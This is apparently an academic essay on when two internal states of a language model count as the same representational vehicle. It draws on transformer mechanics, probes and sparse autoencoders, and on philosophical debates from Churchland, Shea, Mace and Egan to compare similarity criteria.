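# Individuating representational vehicles across layers, token positions and model versions

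## Vehicles, contents and the parts of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the outputs of trained neural networks by examining their internal states. In language models, researchers look for internal states that correspond to something recognisable, such as an emotion, a place or the language of the input. They usually call such a state a feature or a representation. They claim, for example, that a model has a feature for sadness, and that this feature persists from layer to layer, recurs at many words and survives further training. To make any of these claims, they need a rule for deciding whether two internal states are one representation or two.

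Suppose a researcher finds that a direction at layer 10 of a model tracks sadness, meaning that the model's internal state extends further along it when the text is sadder. The researcher finds the direction again at layer 20, at another word of the same text, and in a copy of the model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on new data). These could be one representation in four places, four representations, or some number in between.

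The same question arises in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, averaged its internal states over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them one vector per emotion at each layer. They took most measurements with vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, at single tokens such as the colon before the assistant's reply. They also applied the same vectors to the model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They wrote, "We assume that emotion vectors retain their meaning across post-training", and reported results consistent with this assumption. They did not try to measure whether the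 directions that the model uses for emotions had changed. That would need separate evidence, because a fixed direction can keep its meaning while the model starts to use an additional direction for the same emotion.

### The grid of layers and token positions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. This can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Each cell holds one vector, the residual stream at that position after that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says this vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020,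 has 96 layers, so a ten-token sentence fills 960 cells, plus a bottom row of ten vectors for the tokens themselves.

Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. Each layer consists of an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds a vector of its own to what is already there. For the standard transformer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give an update rule that comes to this in each cell:

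h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

Here a(ℓ, t) is the output of attention and m(ℓ, t) the output of the MLP. The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part uses it. The vector in any cell therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything attention and the MLPs have added in that column so far.

The MLP treats every column separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Attention is the only part that moves information from one column to another. It consists of several heads, and at position t each head computes a weight A(t, s) for every position s up to and including t. It then adds to column t the sum, over all these s, of

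A(t, s) · W R h(ℓ−1, s)

The matrix R extracts some of the information at position s, and the matrix W places it in the vector at position t. These matrices need not preserve directions, so information that lay along one direction at position s may lie along another at the later position t.

Because the parts of a layer only add to the residual stream, a contribution from layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do cancel earlier contributions, by adding their negative. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 units along a direction v. A measurement at layer 20 gives 3 if no later layer adds anything along v, but it also gives 3 if layer 14 removes the 3 units and layer 18 recomputes them and adds them again. Measurements at layers 10 and 20 alone therefore cannot distinguish a contribution that lasted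 from one that the model removed and replaced.

The residual stream also has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it to compensate, and obtain a model with the same behaviour. Single entries of the vector are therefore not special, which is one reason researchers look for directions instead. For the same reason, the same list of numbers need not specify corresponding directions in two separately trained models. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is easier, since fine-tuning starts from the original's weights.

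Several recent models depart from the plain formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from DeepSeek, describes a residual stream several times the usual width, mixed between layers by a matrix of non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. *GHC* (2026) reports that several other language models have adopted a simpler variant with parallel streams that do not mix. In attention residuals, a design that *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews, a block receives a weighted sum of the starting vector and earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content. When a model mixes or reweights its stream, a contribution from layer 10 does not simply stay in place, so any argument that contributions persist because layers only add to the stream needs checking against the architecture.

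### Directions, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the residual stream. The extent of a state h along v is their dot product. In a two-dimensional example with h = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the extent is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Later parts of the model can compute the same number, because multiplying a state by a matrix takes its dot product with each row. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts by such directions. This hypothesis has considerable support but also known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

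A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from h. A linear probe yields the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of v to h while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, asked their model to choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to compute an Elo score, the rating used for chess players, for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" vector at an activity's tokens raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

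Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of requests to illustrate what each kind of result supports. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. A successful intervention shows that changing the state changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

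Probes need a property that someone has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations, without labels. Its encoder turns the state h into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z:

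|h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The penalty, whose weight is λ, keeps most entries at zero for any one state. Each entry is a latent. Latent i has an encoder direction, row i of E, which governs when it is active. It also has a decoder direction, column dᵢ of D, which it contributes to the reconstruction. The two can differ, so "the direction of a latent" is ambiguous unless one says which is meant. For a residual stream of 4,096 entries, an SAE eight times as wide has 32,768 latents. In one common variant, the designer fixes how many latents may be active at once, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range.

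An ordinary SAE belongs to one layer. SAEs for layers 10 and 20 have separate dictionaries, and latent 500 in one has no built-in relation to latent 500 in the other. (Crosscoders, which use a single set of latents for several layers or models, are one response to this.)

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state or structure that carries the information and affects other states. The content is the object, property or proposition that the vehicle represents. A vehicle need not share the properties of its content. On a map, for example, a blue line is the vehicle and a river is the content, but the line is not made of water.

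Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, took the distinction between vehicles and contents as familiar from earlier work by Dennett and Millikan, and warned against reading the properties of contents into vehicles. For example, a person can reason about a geometrical figure in view, or reason in a similar way about an imagined one. The vehicles may be the same in both cases, but they need not be, and to assume one vehicle because there is one content would be "to project sameness from contents to vehicles". If vehicles can extend beyond the brain, a possibility Hurley raised and left open, the vehicle of the reasoning about the visible figure might even include pen and paper.

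Hurley wrote about persons and their brains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to neural networks, where it separates two lines of research. One concerns what contents models represent, for instance whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only the way words are distributed in text. The other concerns whether the vehicles are neurons or directions, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts. Williams and colleagues also point out that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate activation a representation. In the stricter philosophical sense, a state is a vehicle only if its function is to carry its content. What makes a vehicle represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things, is still disputed.

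### What "feature" refers to

Interpretability papers mostly speak of features, and they use the word for both vehicles and contents. Williams and colleagues note that it sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes something the input shows or expresses, such as a curved line in a picture or a positive tone in a text. A 2024 post by the philosopher Iwan Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. *Zoom In* (2020), an article on image-recognition networks by Chris Olah and colleagues, says that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. It also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the picture. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties to which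 a neuron may respond, such as the colour red, but it also says that curve detectors "are a feature".

Later definitions still disagree about whether a feature is a vehicle or a content. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as "Directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts", which are vehicles, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations", which are contents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word both ways, saying that a network represents "input features" as directions and calling an SAE's decoder weights "feature directions". *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes the two by calling the pattern in the input a feature and the direction that encodes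 it a feature vector. But its notation numbers features separately in each layer, so a pattern that layers 10 and 20 both encode gets two entries.

Even researchers who mean something internal use different units. Joshi and colleagues list neurons, directions, SAE dictionary elements and components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular computation), but they themselves count any subspace of the representation space as a feature, interpretable or not. Barez and colleagues count only geometric structures whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. On counting, they caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures by which the model represents refusal.

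Claims about persistence are therefore ambiguous. "The sadness feature is present at layers 10 and 20" can be a claim about content, which is true if both layers represent sadness by any means, or a claim about the vehicle, which requires the same internal structure at both layers. A probe that succeeds at both layers supports at most the claim about content.

### Types, occurrences and the four combinations

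The sentence "The cat saw the dog" has five words if you count every instance. It has four distinct words if "The" and "the" count as the same word, and five if the capital letter makes them different. Philosophers call the distinct words types and their instances tokens. Since a token in a language model is a piece of text, "occurrence" is the clearer term for a single instance.

Each occurrence of a vehicle has an address made up of a model version, an input, a layer and a token position. A type is a kind that can have many occurrences. A direction is a candidate type because it has no position of its own and the states in many cells can extend along it. The direction that appeared at layer 10, at layer 20, at another word and in the fine-tuned model has at least four occurrences on any view. How many types these occurrences fall under depends on the rule for grouping them, as it did with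 the capital letter.

Types and occurrences also need different explanations. Hurley distinguishes the processes that explain a thought on a particular occasion from those, such as upbringing and evolution, that explain why thoughts of that type exist. In a language model, the computation on the current input explains an occurrence, while training explains why the model has the type.

Sameness of vehicle and sameness of content can vary independently:

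| Vehicle | Content | Everyday example | Possible case in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The word "seven" on two pages of a book | One direction tracks sadness at two different words |
| Same | Different | "Bank" in "river bank" and in "savings bank" | One direction tracks sadness before fine-tuning and something else afterwards |
| Different | Same | "7" and "VII" | Two nearly perpendicular directions both track sadness |
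| Different | Different | "Seven" and "bank" | One direction tracks sadness, another tracks whether the text is in French |

Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" to show that identifying a concept may require context. How we classify the example depends on the rule for individuating vehicles. If we go by spelling, "bank" is one word with two meanings. If we instead follow a dictionary that lists two nouns with separate histories, there are two words, and the example belongs in the last row of the table.

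Contents are similarly hard to individuate. Sofroniew and colleagues computed separate vectors for the emotion of the party who is speaking and the emotion of the other party to the conversation, and found that the two vectors for the same emotion word were nearly perpendicular. The two vectors for sadness could be two vehicles for one content, or they could differ in content, with one meaning that the speaker is sad and the other that the listener is. The other-party vectors also seem to reflect how the speaker might react, which supports the second description, though not decisively.

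A shared label such as "sadness" therefore shows at most that the direction at layer 10 and its three later appearances have the same content. To decide whether they are the same vehicle, we need a rule that identifies internal states without mentioning what they represent. Philosophical theories of vehicles offer several such rules, and interpretability researchers have their own measures, such as the cosine similarity between two directions.

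## Philosophical accounts of when two vehicles are the same

In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland disagreed with Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore about whether two neural networks with different units could share a representation. The networks were small, usually with one hidden layer between the input and output units. Each unit (an artificial neuron) has an activation, a number that depends on the activations of the units before it and on the weights of the connections between them. Two networks can learn the same task with different numbers of hidden units. Even with the same number of hidden units, networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different weights.

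Churchland at first treated each hidden unit as an axis of a space, so that a pattern of activation over ten units was a point in ten dimensions. Each axis stood for some property, and a pattern's content depended on its position along each axis. Fodor and Lepore objected that two people can share a thought even though their neurons and connections differ. They concluded that networks could not be plausible models of thinking without a way to establish that different patterns have the same or similar content (Townsend 2023, *Representation in Neural Networks*). Churchland's account could not be used to compare networks with different numbers of units. For networks of equal size, one would still have to find out which property each unit stood for before matching the axes.

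### Comparing distances instead of units

By 1998 Churchland had changed the account so that a point's content depended on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to the environment. The change drew on an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which Shea (2003) describes in detail in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*.

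Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 samples from the *Munsell Book of Color* into five colours. They encoded the samples in four ways, for networks with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. After training, they presented every sample again, recorded the hidden layer's activations, and calculated the distance in activation space between the two samples in each of the 196,251 possible pairs. They ranked the pairs from closest to farthest and compared the rankings of different networks with a statistic that runs from −1 for a perfect mismatch to +1 for a perfect match.

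Suppose network A has two hidden units, whose activations are (0, 0) for red, (0, 0.2) for orange and (0.6, 0.8) for blue. Network B has three hidden units, whose activations are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for red, (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for orange and (0.7, 0.7, 0.8) for blue.

| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Orange and blue | 0.85 | 0.98 |
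| Red and blue | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The two networks share no axes, but they rank the pairs in the same order and would score +1. Rotating either space would not change any of its distances, so the comparison would also work in the residual stream of a transformer, where no set of axes is special.

Laakso and Cottrell found high similarity scores between all their networks except those with fewer than three hidden units. The input layers did not score highly when compared the same way, so the similarity between the networks did not simply come from the input encodings.

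Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that an extra hidden unit adds an extra dimension of meaning. On their view, if one network's dimensions are *wet* and *potable*, and another's are *wet*, *potable* and *H2O*, their states differ in content, so a test that matches them does not measure content. They also argued that states can be similar in content only if states can be identical in content.

Shea answers that the argument about dimensions still depends on each unit having its own meaning, an assumption that Churchland's new account abandons. In reply to the other argument, Shea agrees that similarity requires the possibility of identity, but points out that two networks would score +1 if they had the same architecture and starting weights and saw the same samples in the same order.

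That answer shows that the scale has an upper end, but a score of +1 would not by itself establish that two networks have the same content. A network that sorts smells could happen to arrange them just as another network arranges colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by comparing only networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. Their comparison therefore relies on the shared samples and task as well as on the distances.

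A low score is also hard to interpret, because two networks may represent the same properties but arrange them differently. Townsend trained a wider range of networks and found consistent arrangements for colour categories, but networks that categorised faces could arrange the faces differently and still be accurate. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis, a method of this kind that is common in neuroscience, can mislead researchers about the mechanisms they are comparing.

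The statistic also gives only one score for two entire layers, so it cannot be used to tell where one vehicle in a layer ends and the next begins.

### Shea's clusters

Shea's thesis proposes an answer to this question. A network's architecture, weights and activation function determine its response to every input, so in one sense they describe it completely. But if two networks learn the same task and end up with weights that show no obvious similarity, a list of the weights does not explain why both succeed. Shea therefore looks for a way of typing vehicles that meets four requirements:

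1. It abstracts away from individual weights and particular patterns of activation.
2. It captures a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
3. It applies to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It helps to explain how a network responds correctly to new inputs that were not in its training set.

It must also identify the vehicles without mentioning what they represent. Shea (2007) keeps the four requirements in almost the same words in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*.

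Shea argues that single units do not generally meet the conditions for being vehicles. A hidden unit often responds to an odd mixture of inputs, so treating it as a vehicle means giving it a complicated content with many "or"s in it. If the content of a pattern is the combination of its units' contents, then adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Different networks rarely have matching units, and it is unclear how the contents of units would explain success on new inputs. If responding more to some inputs than to others were enough to give a unit content, the units of a network with random weights would have contents before the network had learned anything. Shea does count single units as vehicles in the output layer, where training assigns one unit to each answer.

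Shea proposes that the vehicles in hidden layers are clusters in activation space. To find them, a researcher presents the training samples that the network classifies correctly, plots the resulting activations as points, and groups points that are close to each other and far from the rest. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted written English into phonemes, the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although the outputs were individual phonemes and none of them marked that distinction. In many networks, new inputs also produce activations that fall into the existing clusters. This helps explain how such a network generalises, because it treats a new input as it treated earlier ones that share some relevant property.

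In the modest version of the proposal, the centre of each cluster is a basic vehicle and other patterns are combinations of these centres. In the radical version, all patterns within a cluster count as the same vehicle. Shea compares this to a digital computer, which might treat every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. Shea admits that the comparison is inexact, because later layers may use differences within a cluster. In a language model, how far a state lies along a direction may affect later processing. If all the states for sad text formed one cluster, the radical version would count the states for slightly sad and very sad text as the same vehicle.

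A language model also represents many things at once. The state at one token may reflect that the text is sad, that it is in French and that a quotation is open, so it need not fall into a single cluster for sadness. Shea allows for such combinations and suggests looking for the basic components that generate the observed points. But many sets of components can usually account for the same points equally well, and Shea prefers components that sometimes occur on their own. A sparse autoencoder makes a similar choice by penalising solutions in which many latents are active at once. This penalty is an assumption about the model's vehicles and needs its own support.

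It is also debatable whether Shea's method identifies clusters without using content. It uses only samples that the network classifies correctly, and correctness depends on what the outputs represent. Shea replies that the samples only help researchers find the important regions. Researchers can then specify each region by its position in activation space, without mentioning anything outside the network. This reply is convincing where the clusters are clearly separate. But Shea also suggests that, in a refined version of the analysis, researchers should consider which choice gives simpler contents when deciding whether to merge or split clusters. In those cases, content helps determine where one vehicle ends and another begins.

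### Polytopes

Shea argues that nearby points can be grouped because they give the next layer similar inputs. But the next layer may amplify a small difference in one part of the space and be unaffected by a large one elsewhere. Shea therefore refines the analysis by adjusting the clusters according to how differences between points affect the next layer.

In *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, Azhar (2014) relies more heavily on such effects. Azhar's vehicles are polytopes, which are flat-sided regions such as polygons or cubes, in the hidden layer's activation space. Each polytope contains the possible activations that lead to a particular output. Its content is the class of inputs with which it shares the most mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

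Suppose a network with two hidden units outputs "red" whenever their activations sum to more than 1. The states (0.10, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.10) are 1.2 apart and would probably belong to different clusters, but they fall in the same polytope because both produce "red". The states (0.49, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.50) are only 0.02 apart, but they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

The two proposals therefore disagree about which states are the same vehicle. Azhar's polytopes have sharp boundaries and cover states that no sample has produced. But if their boundaries come only from the final output, they cannot mark distinctions that the network makes before the output, such as NETtalk's distinction between vowels and consonants. Clusters can mark these distinctions, though their edges may be vague and depend on the choice of samples.

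In interpretability research, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also proposes polytopes, as an alternative to directions. Their boundaries are where individual units switch on or off, and within each polytope a ReLU network computes a single linear function plus a constant. These polytopes can be much smaller than Azhar's, because many combinations of active units can lead to the same output.

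### Burnston on whole populations

Clusters and polytopes both belong to an entire layer. Many accounts of the brain instead assign each content to a separate part, such as a cell or a group of cells, and treat the causal links between the parts as the steps of an algorithm. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston (2020) calls this view algorithmic homuncularism and attributes it to Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Burnston argues that the view fits badly with recent recordings from groups of neurons.

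One of Burnston's examples is a 2013 study in which Mante and colleagues showed monkeys a field of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to move their eyes left or right according to either the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded prefrontal cells responded to several of these variables at once, so motion and colour did not have separate groups of cells. Mante and colleagues then looked for combinations of activity across all the cells that varied with motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Motion and colour both affected the population whichever one was relevant, but only the relevant one moved its activity along the axis for the choice.

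Burnston infers that such analyses do not isolate separate vehicles for separate contents, because the measure for each variable uses the entire population. Shea argues that the results fit the 2018 account, but Burnston disputes this. Burnston remains a realist about vehicles in a more limited sense. On this view, a population is a physical system whose activity carries content, and we can distinguish vehicles by the different ways task variables influence how that activity develops over time.

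This is a strong argument against assigning one content to each cell, but a weaker one against assigning contents to directions. Two directions can use all the same units and still be distinct, just as north-east and north-west are distinct though both have a northward component. The directions in the monkey study need some caution because the researchers found them by looking for activity that varied with variables chosen in advance, and their method made the axes perpendicular. The perpendicular axes are therefore no evidence that the brain keeps the variables separate.

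### Mace's vehicle indeterminacy problem

Burnston, Shea and the philosopher Frances Egan all hold that vehicles are real, even where they disagree about content. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, questions whether neuroscience supports this realism. The argument runs as follows:

1. We have reason to think that a vehicle is real if we can detect it at different times, in different brains and with different tools, since it is then unlikely to be a product of one method.
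2. Detecting it repeatedly means re-identifying it, that is, showing that two occurrences are the same pattern.
3. No two patterns of brain activity are exactly alike, so re-identifying a pattern requires a measure of similarity.
4. Things are similar only in some respect, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman warned in 1972, and no established theory says which respects matter for vehicles.
5. Neuroscientists choose the respects by coarse-graining, which means suppressing some of the variation between patterns.
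6. Coarse-graining may discard properties that matter to the brain, or merge several vehicles into one.
7. Successful re-identification therefore does not show that the patterns are real vehicles.

When a group of neurons is active during a memory, researchers looking for the same group in another animal have to decide whether to match the number of cells, the connections among them, or their connections to other regions. For a sequence of spikes (a neuron's brief electrical pulses), they have to decide whether exact timing matters or only the rate. In practice, they smooth the spikes over time, average over animals, or count any active group in roughly the right place as the same.

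Mace considers other ways to show that a vehicle is real and argues that they lead back to the same problem. A better instrument would help only if we knew it detected real vehicles, and we would check this by comparing its results with those of other instruments. Altering a pattern and observing the effect would provide good evidence, but current interventions in the brain change too many things at once. Mace concludes that coarse-graining vindicates the practice of neuroscientists but not realism about vehicles.

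The argument shows that re-identification under some chosen coarse-graining is not enough to establish realism, but it does not show that vehicles are unreal or that every coarse-graining is arbitrary. In Shea's computer, it is correct to group 0.3 and 0.9 volts together because the transistors respond to both in the same way. A realist about brains can hope for similar groupings, in which differences between groups affect later processing but differences within a group do not. Mace has shown that neuroscientists often cannot check whether a grouping meets this condition, which is a limit on their knowledge.

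Mace accepts this description in a later post. In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace calls the problem epistemic and divides it into two parts. Vehicle indefinity is uncertainty about which properties mark a vehicle's boundary, for instance whether adding a neuron to a group gives a new vehicle or a better approximation to the same one. Vehicle disjunctivism is uncertainty about which of several candidates, such as molecules, synapses or groups of cells, is the real vehicle. Mace thinks the usual scientific remedies fail here and recommends pragmatism about vehicles. That recommendation is harder to justify for a system where those remedies work better.

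### What full access to the weights changes

A language model may be such a system. Its developers can read every weight and activation, run the same input twice, and change one number while holding the rest of the state at that point fixed. This largely removes Mace's difficulties with imprecise instruments and interventions. It also removes much of the uncertainty between rival candidates, because researchers can alter each one separately and compare the effects. Mante and colleagues had a similar advantage with an artificial network they trained on the monkeys' task, since they could give it brief pulses of motion or colour and see which ones moved it towards a choice.

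But access to the weights does not settle which differences to ignore. Shea's argument began with the observation that weights can describe a network completely without revealing what it shares with another. The same problem can arise within a single model. Suppose two states have values of 3.0 and 3.4 along some direction. One later component checks only whether the value is above 1, so it gives the same result for both. Another multiplies the value by 10, giving 30 and 34. We can calculate both components' results exactly, but whether the two states count as the same depends on which component we consider, or on how much difference in the final output we tolerate.

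Full access replaces much of Mace's uncertainty with a choice of measure that researchers can state openly and test. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the computational literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity between neural systems, and calls for agreement on core principles. There may be no single right choice, because, as Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models*, a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. A rule that works for one kind could then fail for another.

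### Can we find vehicles without assigning content?

A rule for when two vehicles are the same is supposed to identify vehicles without mentioning their contents. Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) depends on this being possible. According to Egan, vehicles are real physical structures that carry out computations, while content is a useful gloss that scientists add to connect the computations with the outside world and is not part of the scientific theory proper.

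Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists cannot find vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for a brain signal that correlates with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally take the signal to represent that variable. They then revise the vehicle, the content and the function together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of spikes instead of their rate, or a population of cells instead of a single one. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this work to lie outside the theory.

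In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan responds that the variable in an experiment is not itself a content. It is a causal fact that a cell fires when an edge appears, and this fact belongs in the theory whether or not anyone says that the cell represents the edge. A researcher may first guess that certain cells represent edges, then find the structures involved, measure exactly what they respond to, and revise the guess. Egan accepts that the guess helped the researcher find the vehicle but denies that the guessed content is therefore essential to the vehicle.

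Egan's distinction between discovering a vehicle and defining it is sound, and interpretability illustrates it clearly. A researcher needs labelled examples of sad text to train a probe for sadness, but the resulting direction is a list of numbers that the researcher can write down, compare with other directions and use for steering without mentioning sadness. A sparse autoencoder does not need labels even to find candidate vehicles, although separately trained ones can find different candidates. Mace also grants, in an exchange below the later post, that the concerns about vehicles could be restated as problems in identifying causal structure "without too much loss".

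Mace and Roskies are right about a narrower class of cases, where the only basis for drawing a boundary is a proposed content. If a researcher merges two groups of states only because both seem to be about sadness, it would be circular to cite the merged group as evidence that the model has a single vehicle for sadness.

### Drift in brains

Neuroscientists who record from the same animals for days or weeks often find that the cells active in a familiar situation gradually change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. Mace cites Sarah Robins's 2020 paper *Stable Engrams and Neural Dynamics* to support the claim that a vehicle can change without its content changing. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) Mace adds that even the vehicle may stay the same when the pattern of activity changes, since we do not know which properties of the pattern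 matter.

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule for deciding when two vehicles are the same. On Monday, cells 1 to 10 fire when a mouse enters room A, and cells 21 to 30 fire when it enters room B. By Friday each pattern has shifted up by five cells, and a week later by five more, so cells 11 to 20 now fire for room A and cells 31 to 40 for room B. The mouse recognises both rooms throughout.

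If a vehicle is a particular set of cells, the vehicle for room A is half replaced by Friday and entirely replaced a week later. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison finds the same arrangement each time, because the patterns for the two rooms always differ in 20 cells and so stay the same distance apart. If vehicles are clusters, the answer depends on which days are recorded. Recordings from only the first and last days form two clusters for room A, but daily recordings of a gradual change might form one long cluster. If vehicles are polytopes, the answer depends on the cells that receive the signals. If their connections have stayed the same and they respond to the old and new patterns alike, both patterns lie in one region and count as one vehicle. If their connections have changed to keep up with the drift, the region itself has moved, and we need a further rule to decide whether it is still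 the same region.

To distinguish these last two possibilities, a neuroscientist would have to track both the drifting cells and their outgoing connections in a living animal over several weeks. Developers training a language model can save all its weights at regular intervals and run the same text through each saved copy.

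## Five criteria of sameness and how they come apart

Researchers with full access to a model's weights can turn the philosophers' rules into measurements. Interpretability research supplies five criteria for when two candidate vehicles are the same: they have the same direction, firing pattern, causal role, place in the geometry of their layer, or lineage. These criteria can give five different counts of the vehicles in a single model.

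### The criteria and their tests

Suppose one SAE latent at layer 10 has the decoder direction u, and another at layer 20 has the decoder direction v. The quickest test compares the two directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a value of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance. But the formula doesn't include a threshold for counting two directions as the same, so researchers have to choose one.

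To compare firing patterns, a researcher runs the same text through the model and records the activations of the two latents at every token, x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used this correlation measure to match latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens, with a threshold of 0.95. They also tried the cosine between decoder directions, but early results were not promising. They pointed out that a model might reorganise its residual stream from layer to layer, and that the cosine ignores the data passing through the model. Correlation does take that data into account, but the result then depends on which data the researcher chooses. If the French texts in the sample are also its only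 recipes, a latent for French and a latent for recipes will look like one latent.

To test whether two states have the same causal role, a researcher removes or increases one, records how the model's scores for the possible next tokens change, does the same with the other, and correlates the two sets of changes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, did this for single entries of the residual stream in two separately trained models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For ten pairs of entries, one from each model, the activations suggested a match with the sign reversed. The changes in the scores had an average correlation of 0.185 when Sweeney pushed the two entries in opposite directions, and −0.010 when he pushed them the same way. The reversed sign was therefore real, but 0.185 is far from an identical role. A perfect match is unlikely even between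 layers of one model, since a change at layer 10 passes through ten more layers than a change at layer 20.

Two states meet the geometric criterion if the first has the same distances to a set of other states in its layer as the second has to their counterparts. Laakso and Cottrell could pair states across networks because every network saw the same colour samples. The latents in two dictionaries don't come paired in this way, and the distances may not determine a pairing. For example, four latents at the corners of a square can be matched to the corners of another square of the same size in eight ways that preserve every distance.

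Lineage requires a chain of states, each arising from the one before. Within a single run, a researcher can test a link in the chain by removing the earlier state and checking whether the later one weakens. Balcells and colleagues did this by setting latents to zero, and found that the correlation between two latents only weakly tracked the effect of one on the other. A lineage can also branch. If a direction at layer 10 feeds two different directions at layer 20, both descend from it, but that does not make them the same as each other.

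Across training, the links are small updates to the same weights. Sweeney tested how well activation matching could recover such a lineage. Before fine-tuning several copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney reordered the entries of each copy's residual stream and flipped some signs, adjusting the weights so that the model behaved the same. Sweeney therefore knew the correct matches. After 1,500 training steps, comparing the final copies directly recovered 60.3% of the matches between entries. Matching each saved version to the next, every two steps, and chaining the results recovered 91.1%.

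On Llama-3.2-1B, the chained method scored 66.9%, slightly worse than the direct method's 70.3%. In its worst chain, two bad steps scrambled almost all of the 2,048 entries, and the later steps, though correct, carried the errors forward. Keeping the initial map gave 100% in both models, because nothing in the experiment reordered the entries again after training began. A developer who has kept a record of which weights became which doesn't need to reconstruct the lineage from similarity.

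### Why a label is not a criterion

Researchers often introduce a feature with a short label, such as "sadness", which they or another model wrote after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The label describes the feature's content, so two different vehicles can share a label, just as "7" and "VII" both represent the number seven.

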